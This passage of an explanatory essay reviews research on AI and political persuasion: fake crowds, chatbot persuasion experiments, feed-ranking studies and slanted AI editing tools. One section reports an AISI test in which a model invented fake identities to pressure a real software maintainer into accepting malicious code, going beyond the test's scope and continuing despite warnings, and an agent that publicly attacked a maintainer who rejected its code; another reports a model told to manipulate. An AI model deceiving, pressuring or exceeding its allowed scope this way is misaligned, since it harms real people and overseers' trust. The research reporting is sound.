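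The strongest defence of secrecy is that people may respond differently if they know they are arguing with AI. That doesn't explain why the researchers couldn't have asked the moderators first, and it doesn't justify inventing a trauma. Some users also questioned the study's value as research, since the researchers could not be sure that everyone who replied was human.

### A model that invented its own supporters

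People had set out to persuade other people in the Zurich study, but in July 2026 an AI system used fake supporters without anyone asking it to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes the case in its *Incident Report*. AISI had given several models a cybersecurity challenge in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network.

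One of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, tried to solve the challenge by getting malicious code into a real software project unrelated to the test. It needed approval from the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The model created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

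AISI reports that nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. The model apparently used social pressure to complete its task. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) ("An Anthropic model continued a cyberattack against a real person") reports that Anthropic called this a severe form of dishonesty, which it had not seen in its internal evaluations.

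The test conditions made the behaviour more likely. AISI had allowed internet access and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of its 43 runs. In some runs a faulty prompt led the model to believe it had to do this to succeed, but it also exceeded the scope in some runs with the correct instructions. AISI had not told the model to avoid deceiving people because it assumed the model's training made this unnecessary.

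The model may also have treated the maintainer as part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident without internet access. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. The more they added, the more often the model correctly said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. Yet even with all 16 pieces, it attacked in every replay they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 replays.

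Anthropic's replays suggest that the model was easier to stop before an attack began than during one. Infobae reports that an explicit warning in the notes about harm to real people, placed there before the attack began, cut the share of replays in which the model started an attack from 83% to 13%. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of cases, or 5% when the researchers inserted evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic calls this tendency to continue "momentum", because the model's own progress notes seemed to confirm that its plan was acceptable.

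Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that other models started the attack less often, in 0–13% of Anthropic's replays. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, but they think this may partly be because it more often recognised that it might be in a test. If so, the result is weaker evidence of how it would act elsewhere.

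Anthropic also describes an incident outside a test. A maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs, rejected code from an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to try to reverse the decision. In both cases, an agent put social pressure on one person who was blocking its task, and was not trying to change a population's opinions.

Both maintainers could also examine the code themselves. Someone who sees fifty accounts praising a new tax can read the proposal but can't check as directly whether it will work. Fake supporters might therefore be more effective in politics than they were in these incidents, although neither incident tested that.

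### Small audiences and wider distrust

A fake crowd can influence only the people who see it. Suppose a campaign has 1,000 accounts with 50 followers each, but 45 of each account's followers are other campaign accounts. The campaign then has at most 5,000 real followers. If a tenth of them see a message, it reaches 500 people, while a celebrity with 500,000 followers would reach 50,000 at the same rate. The agents in the California simulation mostly re-shared each other's posts, which on a real platform could produce a lot of activity with few people seeing it.

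Ranking systems can show posts to strangers, so accounts can be seen without having many followers. But Schroeder and colleagues suggest that if AI-written posts flood the feeds, both platforms and users may rely more on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. This could make new fake accounts less visible, along with ordinary people, who also have few followers. In Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues note, however, that the operation also aimed to spread uncertainty and distrust.

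An operator with that aim may not mind getting caught, because once people know that crowds can be fake, they have a reason to doubt real ones. Suppose ten people live beside the river, and each would report dead fish with a probability of 60% if the factory had polluted it and 30% if it hadn't. All ten post a report. The reader wonders whether a single operator wrote them all and would have posted them whether or not the factory had polluted the river.

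| Chance the reader gave beforehand to a single operator | Belief in pollution after ten reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 62% |
| 10% | 51% |

A little suspicion has such a large effect because, even if the factory had polluted the river, ten real residents would all post only 0.6% of the time, whereas the operator always produces ten reports. The reader is reasoning correctly, but if the residents are real, she has dismissed ten honest witnesses. The factory's owner could benefit from this without posting anything, or could falsely accuse the residents of being bots.

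Few people are likely to reason this precisely, and many will never suspect anything. Distrust also has benefits, since it protects people from fake crowds and may lead them to news organisations that check their sources. In the river example, a water test by a named laboratory could still convince the suspicious reader, because its value doesn't depend on how many accounts repeat the result.

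## What AI conversations do to opinions, and by what means

A single chatbot can respond to a person's particular doubts, unlike a crowd of accounts repeating a slogan. Some of the largest experiments on AI and public opinion have tested such conversations.

### How far one conversation moves people

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 AI models. The model argued for one of 707 political positions, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

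Hackenburg and colleagues found that reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, while a conversation with the same model moved it by about 9. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 10.5. By contrast, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues had a much larger sample than earlier studies, so they could detect smaller differences.

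Opinions about well-known politicians moved less. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of chatbots during real election campaigns. In the United States, 2,306 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the average shift at 2–3 points on a 100-point scale running from one candidate to the other, while *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts* (Petrova, 2025) puts it at nearly four. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements.

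The shifts were larger in Canada and Poland, where Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments in 2025. Canadians who had talked to a chatbot supporting Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than those whose chatbot supported his rival, Pierre Poilievre. Support for Poilievre was 9.8 points higher among those whose chatbot supported him. In Poland, the corresponding differences were 9.5 points for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki.

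These figures compare two chatbots that argued for opposing candidates, so each chatbot's own effect was smaller. Compared with the same people's answers before the conversation, the pro-Carney chatbot raised support for him by 5 points, and the pro-Poilievre chatbot raised support for him by 7.2.

People may change their opinions more when they know less about a subject. In Massachusetts, chatbots' arguments shifted support for a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs by more than ten points. Opinions of Trump may have been harder to shift because most Americans had already heard a great deal about him.

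The American chatbots also made supporters of the candidate they promoted slightly more likely to say they would vote, by between 2 and 3 points. Their attempts to discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting had no detectable effect.

### AI against champion debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compares AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the ten issues and were paid for about eight hours of research, and the best performers could win up to £1,000. The researchers did not tell the people being persuaded whether their partner was human.

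| Persuader | Change in opinion, compared with a neutral chat (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Crowd workers who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without these limits | about 13–14 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations, but their improvement was not statistically significant. Among people who had opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. Many opponents therefore changed their minds once they were in the conversation, although they should be hard to convert if people discount evidence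 they dislike.

In another experiment, people talked to AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The sums were tiny, and the canvassers had to type every message, so they might do better in person.

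### How much of the effect lasts

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. The later comparison with human experts had a longer follow-up, typically ten months for most of its conversations about political issues. By then AI's effect had dropped to 1.9 points, about 14% of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, a separate follow-up after four and a half months found no detectable effect of either AI or the canvassers on a new donation.

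If 60% of the remaining opinion change faded every month, almost none would be left after ten months. The 14% therefore suggests that most of the fading happens early, although the two studies used different models and issues.

Lin and colleagues report that about a third of the American effect remained more than a month later, based on how much of each person's immediate change persisted. When they compared people who had talked to one chatbot with people who had talked to the other, the difference in candidate preference was 26% of its original size and not statistically significant. The first method, which they prefer, is better at detecting small lasting effects, but its estimate can include changes that the conversation did not cause.

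### Whether a changed opinion leads to action

In April 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues published petition experiments that measured both the opinions and the behaviour of 14,779 British adults. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and submitted the form. Conversations with AI raised the share who did this by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

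The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the other experiment. Neither correlation was statistically significant. Giving people information about the issue was the most effective strategy for changing opinions but the least effective for getting signatures.

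There were few approaches to compare, and their effects on signing differed only modestly, so the researchers could have missed a moderate relationship. The correlations also describe approaches, not individuals, so they don't show that someone who came to support a petition was no more likely to sign it.

The extra signatures likely came mostly from existing supporters, while opinions changed mainly among everyone else. Supporters already have reasons to oppose nuclear weapons, but they may need prompting to fill in the form. Information can still help if it concerns the action itself. In the donation experiment, for example, the AI system was instructed to explain what a gift would achieve.

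### Why facts did most of the work

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight strategies. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Two well-known psychological techniques did worse than that basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws people out about their experiences.

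The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Strategies that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The correlation was strong, at 0.77, but its 95% interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99 because there were so few strategies. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions.

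Lin and colleagues tested the role of facts more directly by telling some chatbots to avoid them. In Canada, this cut Poilievre's gain from 7.2 percentage points to 2.5. But the researchers found no significant drop in stated votes for Carney or for either Polish candidate, so this result may not apply generally.

The AI systems wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the expert human debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

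This supports the idea that AI is more persuasive because it supplies more information, but the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. At 0.3 points per claim, removing 25 claims would have reduced the effect by 7.5 points, but the limits reduced it by only 4.2. Extra claims may therefore matter less once a conversation already contains many. The coached debaters also matched the slowed-down AI while making fewer than five claims per conversation, so they must have compensated for making fewer claims in some other way.

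It is also unclear why people are more persuaded when they are given more claims. Each claim may persuade them a little, or a larger number may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person. People may also take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without judging the claims themselves.

### True and false claims

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that 81% were accurate. But the settings that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

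The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions. Such a system would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who disagreed at the start. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims and 16% across the experiments. Its users would therefore see more than three times as many accurate claims, but also about seven inaccurate ones instead of about one.

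The falsehoods may be a by-product of producing so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

Making false claims did not seem to disadvantage the persuader either. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes in opinion. People whose conversation partner had made more false claims were hardly any more likely to feel that the partner had lied.

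Telling a model to be truthful doesn't fully prevent inaccurate claims. Lin and colleagues instructed their chatbots to stick to facts, yet those supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. The researchers checked the American claims with another AI system, which could itself be biased, but a group of 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans generally agreed with its judgements.

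### Tailoring, model size and training

Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring arguments to individuals made AI only slightly more persuasive, though many people worry that AI will exploit each voter's weak spots. They tried several methods, from telling the model what the person thought to training it on details such as age, party and ideology. On average, tailoring added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point.

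Argyle and colleagues likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In Poland, Lin and colleagues found that removing personalisation made no significant difference to whom people said they would vote for, but it made the pro-Trzaskowski chatbot less effective at getting his existing supporters to say they would vote.

These results fit Coppock's finding that opposing groups respond to the same information in much the same way. If they do, a campaign gains little by writing a different argument for each group. Personal data could still help a campaign decide whom to contact, but these experiments did not test that.

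Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used for their initial training. Later training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a system on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, a chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies, and the system picked one. Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of two freely available models. The smaller model became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so organisations that cannot afford the largest models can still use persuasive AI.

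The chosen replies contained more factual claims and slightly more inaccuracies. The system had therefore come to favour information by learning from real people's reactions, although nobody had told it to. But it learned what changes minds in a private conversation, and it might have favoured something else if it had learned from shares or angry comments.

### When researchers told a model to manipulate

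Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind deliberately tested manipulation in experiments that asked participants about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. A third of the participants read cards containing one-sided information. Another third talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal but instructions not to deceive them. The rest talked to the same model after the researchers had told it to pursue its goal with specific manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

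In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when it was told to use such techniques, compared with 8.8% when it was not. Both versions changed opinions more than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. The explicit instructions did make the model better at strengthening people's existing views about investments, and only the instructed version reversed more people's preferences about supplements than the cards did. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that the model was least effective overall on health.

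People changed their beliefs less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more where it made them doubt their surroundings or disparaged another group. The result for disparaging another group resembles the popularity of posts that attack political opponents. But the researchers did not randomly assign individual techniques or adjust for having tested many relationships. A model might also appeal to fear because someone is already resisting its other arguments, which would make fear look less effective than it is.

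### Whether persuading with facts can exploit a bias

This evidence suggests that information changes people's minds in conversation more reliably than outrage or fear, so an AI system may not need to exploit emotional weaknesses to be persuasive. But the experiments tested anger much less thoroughly than facts. Lin and colleagues found that emotional appeals were less persuasive, but their chatbots rarely used them. In the study's *Peer Review File* (2025), Nai and Vargiu pointed out that the chatbots' respectful, factual style was unsurprising, since the researchers had instructed them to use it.

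Using facts doesn't guarantee honest persuasion either. If a conversation with 37 claims lasts 14 minutes, the median length in the comparison with human experts, the user has about 23 seconds for each claim, including time to write replies. Few people could check claims that quickly. If the number of claims is what persuades them, the system is exploiting a mental shortcut, even if every claim is true.

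Researchers can't ethically test the most harmful tactics. DeepMind's researchers used fictitious investments and supplements, and told participants so afterwards. They could not frighten people about their own savings or a sick child. King writes that the company is exploring how to test more sensitive subjects, such as deeply held personal beliefs. Until someone finds an acceptable way to do this, weak results for mild appeals to fear are little evidence about severe ones.

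Participants in these experiments were also unusually willing to listen. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), those in Lin and colleagues' study knew the AI system would try to persuade them and still talked to it. People may listen less to a chatbot they distrust. In an experiment described in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. A covert campaign could avoid that reaction by hiding its allegiance, but a chatbot that hid its allegiance for eight weeks in Kalla's experiment changed opinions very little.

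A private conversation also lacks the audience that makes outrage and status competition useful. Someone who gets angry while talking to a chatbot gets no likes, and nobody else sees the anger and copies it. Facts may work better for convincing a person who is willing to talk for ten minutes, and outrage for getting a post in front of people who never agreed to a conversation. None of these experiments tested the two together.

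## What happens to opinions when the feed or the writing tool is tilted

A chatbot can only persuade people who agree to talk to it. A company that runs a social media platform already has its users' attention, so it could favour one side by changing which posts they see. It could also offer an AI tool that edits people's posts and slightly shifts their meaning. Researchers have tested tilted feeds on real users for weeks or months, but have studied tilted writing tools mostly through the text they produce.

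### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 US election, academics and Meta's own researchers changed the feeds of consenting users from 24 September to 23 December. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some people a chronological feed instead of the ranked one (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*). On Facebook, this raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds and cut the share of uncivil posts by almost half, according to Iyer (2023) in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. People also spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, and some spent more on TikTok and YouTube.

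Despite these changes, Guess and colleagues found no significant difference in people's political knowledge, views on issues or affective polarization (how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other).

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of echo chambers. For some of their 23,377 participants, they pushed down all posts from friends, pages and groups on the participant's own political side. These people saw 92 like-minded posts out of 255 on an average day, compared with 143 out of 267 in the comparison group. The researchers detected no change in any of the eight attitudes they measured, which included polarization and belief in false claims, and could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations.

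One likely reason is that Facebook users see little politics. Political posts made up only 6.9% of what the typical user saw, or about 18 of 267 posts a day, and roughly ten of those would come from the user's own side. Removing a third of those ten means three or four fewer a day, for someone who may also watch television news and talk to friends. The replacement posts also came more often from politically neutral sources than from opponents.

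Other changes had no detectable effect on polarization either. One experiment, described by Iyer, removed reshared posts from people's feeds. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports an experiment with about 63,000 users, which removed political advertisements from the feeds of a randomly chosen group in the six weeks before the election. It found no detectable effect on turnout or opinions of the candidates. Most of the presidential advertisements had targeted the candidates' own supporters, so the experiment provides little evidence about advertisements aimed at undecided voters.

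### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

During these experiments, Meta changed the ranked feed with 63 temporary "break-glass" measures, introduced around the election to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Guess and colleagues did not report these measures. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021. That period covers slightly more than half of the experiment, so for much of it Guess and colleagues may have been comparing the chronological feed with a ranked feed that showed less untrustworthy news than usual.

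They had reported that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. If the emergency measures caused the whole 24% drop and were in force throughout, the ranked feed would have contained about 22% less without them (0.591 ÷ 0.76 = 0.78). This estimate is rough, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the amount of election misinformation was changing anyway. But it suggests that the measures could explain a good part of the gap, though not all of it.

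The dispute is mainly about what people saw. Bagchi and colleagues did not show that Facebook's usual algorithm would have changed anyone's opinions, but the experiment can't rule this out because it didn't test that algorithm for the full three months.

Michael Wagner, the professor who evaluated Meta's collaboration with the researchers, concluded that the company had "set the agenda" in ways that affected their independence, but he also called the studies rigorous, according to Iyer. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. But Meta could change its algorithm during the study, and the public still doesn't know when most of the 63 measures took effect. Someone who controls a feed can therefore change what a whole country sees without outsiders being able to reconstruct what happened.

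### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The chronological-feed experiment took the algorithm away from people who may have used it for years. If the algorithm had already influenced their opinions or which accounts they followed, removing it for three months might not undo the effect.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, therefore tested the effects of switching the ranked feed both on and off. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to X's ranked feed or its chronological one and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. X took no part in the study.

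Among people who started with the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved an index of opinions about policy and current news 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). About 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Of those who switched, 41% viewed Ukraine's president negatively, compared with 33% of those who stayed. The change came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved.

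Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on the same index. Neither change affected how people identified with a party or how polarized they were.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the conservative activist accounts that people began to follow while using the ranked feed. Suppose the ranked feed introduces a man to ten political activists and he follows two of them. If he later switches to the chronological feed, he no longer sees the other eight, but he still sees every post by the two he follows. The researchers found that the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed would now contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

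This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. The share of people who followed at least one conservative account rose only from 8.0% to 11.7%, although some who already followed such accounts may have added more. People may also keep an opinion once they have formed it. The researchers did not switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people, which would have tested more directly whether the effect lasts.

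The positive result is also based on only 1,206 people, about a third as many as the finding that switching the algorithm off made no difference. All of them had actively chosen the chronological feed. They were slightly older and better educated than the other participants and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the result, but people who want more control over their feed may also react differently to losing it.

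It is also unclear which part of the ranked feed changed people's opinions. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of it, compared with 14.6% of the chronological feed, while the share of liberal posts was only one point higher. The share of posts by news organisations changed much more, falling from 27% to 11%. People may have moved to the right because they saw more conservative posts, because they saw fewer posts by news organisations, or both.

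The result doesn't show that anyone at X intended to favour conservatives. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm promoted whatever people found engaging, which happened to be more conservative at the time. An owner who deliberately favoured one party might have a larger effect, or might drive away users who noticed.

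### Moving hostile posts up and down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the placement of one kind of post and left the rest of the feed mostly alone. In the summer of 2024, they recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans to install a browser extension that could rearrange their X feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. It flagged posts with at least four, which made up about a tenth of people's feeds.

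The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next seven, it moved flagged posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others. People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale than a comparison group whose feeds stayed the same. People who saw more felt 2.48 points colder than their own comparison group. Both results were barely statistically significant, with confidence intervals that came within 0.2 points of zero, but chance is a less likely explanation because the effects were similar in size and went in opposite directions.

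The treatment that increased hostility comes closest to what a manipulator might do, and it was fairly mild. It added an average of 11 hostile posts a day, while participants saw about 158 posts a day in total. In surveys shown in the feed, participants in this group rated their anger about five points higher on a 100-point scale. By the end of the study the researchers could no longer detect a difference in emotions, but the change in feelings towards the other party remained.

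About 74% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, and the others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how long people used X or how often they liked and reposted, so a platform watching for a drop in engagement might not notice that someone had tilted its feed.

### Six months on three platforms

An effect measured after a week could fade as people get used to the new feed, or keep growing. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X users, from September 2024 to February 2025, with 9,386 people in the final sample. Each person got their normal feeds or one of five alternatives that the researchers hoped would improve relations between political parties. For example, one alternative moved compassionate or well-reasoned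 posts up and insults down, and another added news from reliable sources.

Taken together, the five alternatives reduced polarization by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Individually, only the two alternatives just described had statistically significant effects, of 0.042 and 0.044 SD. The researchers found no significant change in support for political violence, empathy for the other side or knowledge of the news.

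The effect after six months was therefore about the same size as the one Piccardi and colleagues found after a week. This comparison gives no sign that the effect of a tilted feed keeps growing, although the two studies changed feeds in different ways. Stray and colleagues could change feeds only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. A platform that changed its algorithm for everyone could have a larger effect, because politicians and publishers might adapt their posts to it.

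### Why polarization changed in some experiments and not others

| Study | Change to the feed | Duration | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological instead of ranked (Facebook, Instagram) | 3 months | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third fewer like-minded posts (Facebook) | 3 months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on (X) | 7 weeks | 0.12 SD more conservative; polarization unchanged |
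| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm off (X) | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts down or up (X) | 7 days | 2.1 points warmer or 2.5 points colder towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings (Facebook, Reddit, X) | 6 months | Gap in warmth between the parties 1.5 points smaller |

Piccardi and colleagues changed how people on X felt about the other party, but Gauthier and colleagues did not. The most likely reason is that Piccardi and colleagues changed the amount of hostility much more directly, removing about 91% of the hostile posts from people's feeds in one group. Gauthier and colleagues switched on X's whole algorithm, which changed many things at once. Political tweets in the ranked feed were somewhat more hostile when Milli and colleagues examined it earlier in 2023, but Gauthier and colleagues found that the feed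 also contained more entertainment, which may have diluted the hostility.

Facebook's chronological feed cut uncivil posts almost in half without changing polarization, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the explanation. Uncivil posts made up only about 3% of what people saw in Nyhan and colleagues' comparison group. At that rate, halving them removes between one and two posts in every hundred, whereas Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly ten. The chronological feed also showed people more politics and more untrustworthy content, which could have offset the effect of seeing fewer uncivil posts.

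The studies also differed in their participants and measures. Piccardi and colleagues accepted only people whose feeds contained at least 5% political or social content, and surveyed them in the months before an election, the day after the experiment ended. Gauthier and colleagues combined polarization with party identification, which people rarely change in seven weeks.

Adding reliable news reduced polarization in Stray and colleagues' experiment without pushing any posts down, so hostile posts can't be the only part of a feed that matters. The results on X suggest that people's opinions and their hostility toward each other can change separately. Someone trying to change views on Ukraine might therefore need to tilt the feed differently from someone trying to make Americans dislike each other.

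### AI tools that change what people write

A platform can also tilt the posts themselves. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who writes that AI "might be a useful tool" for personalising education and clicks a button to improve the post. The tool returns a call to embrace AI and revolutionise education for every student. The writer is still on the same side but sounds much more certain.

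The researchers had nine language models write or improve posts on 13 disputed topics, using text that people had written, and told the models to preserve the original meaning. Software then scored each text's stance from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). For improved posts, the researchers counted only versions that stayed on the original side, since few people would publish an edit that contradicted them.

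Models often moved posts from both sides in the same direction on average. If they had only made every post more forceful, supporters' and opponents' posts would have moved in opposite directions, and the changes would have tended to cancel out. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, where several of the researchers work, models tended to nudge posts in favour of gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and against atheism and the death penalty. Models from different companies had similar slants.

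The opinions a model gives when asked do not reliably predict how it will edit. Tsirtsis and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.41) between the two. The models' answers to direct questions were favourable to atheism, but their edits tended to make people's posts less favourable to it.

An operator could also choose the slant. When the researchers added an ideological viewpoint to the models' instructions, the edits shifted in predictable directions. The slant in favour of abortion, for instance, weakened and even reversed as the added viewpoint became more conservative. Users might not notice, because they see the edited post but not the instructions.

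These results come from software that scored text. Tsirtsis and colleagues did not test whether people would accept the edits or readers would notice the slant. They cite earlier experiments in which writing with an AI assistant shifted people's expressed opinions without their realizing it.

### One instruction to Grok

On X, people can click "Explain this post" to have Grok, the platform's AI model, add context to someone else's post. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated this feature using the instructions X had published. They asked Grok to explain 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing abortion, five times each. Another language model then judged which side each of the resulting 1,170 statements supported.

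When explaining posts in favour of abortion rights, Grok supported the author's view in 35% of its statements and opposed it in 10%. For posts against abortion, it supported the author's view in more than half of its statements and opposed it in 4%. After accounting for repeated explanations of the same posts, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to back an anti-abortion author than a pro-choice one (95% interval 9 to 38).

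They then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. One of them told Grok to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". Without it, neither Grok's tendency to support anti-abortion posts more often nor its tendency to contradict pro-choice posts more often was statistically significant.

The guideline doesn't mention abortion, so X may not have intended this effect. But the test shows that one general sentence can tilt explanations of a specific political issue. The researchers could trace the tilt to that sentence only because X had made its instructions public. The posts were from 2016 and covered one topic, so Grok's slant could differ on newer posts or other issues. The researchers also did not test whether the explanations changed readers' minds.

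### From tilted posts to a simulated public

To estimate what slanted editing might do to a population, Tsirtsis and colleagues used a simulation. Each simulated person has an opinion between 0 and 1 and repeatedly updates it:

new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in the posts they read

λ (lambda) is how stubborn the person is. If AI edits some of the posts, people respond to the edited opinions instead of the writers' actual opinions. They then write new posts that reflect the change, and the AI tilts those too.

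In a simplified example, everyone starts at 0.50, everyone uses the tool, and it adds 0.02 to each post. If λ is 0.3, the average opinion is 0.514 after one round and eventually settles at about 0.547. The total shift depends heavily on how stubborn people are:

| Stubbornness (λ) | Final shift in opinion | Multiple of the original 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.047 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.180 | 9 |

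The researchers' own simulations used a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users and slants they had measured in a model's edits. When 60% of the simulated users edited every post with AI, the average opinion on abortion moved by up to 8.9 times the tool's initial effect. As in the simplified example, less stubborn users moved further.

The 8.9 is therefore the largest simulated result from a range of assumptions, not a measurement of real people. The simulated users learn about the topic only from each other, with no newspapers or outside events, and they never notice that the posts are slanted. Real people may also be too stubborn for a large effect, as the small effect of covert persuasion in Kalla's experiment suggests.

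The 60% figure also matters because editing tools can tilt a debate only if many people use them. LinkedIn discontinued its tool for improving posts after offering it for more than two years.

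## Why large effects on populations are hard to find

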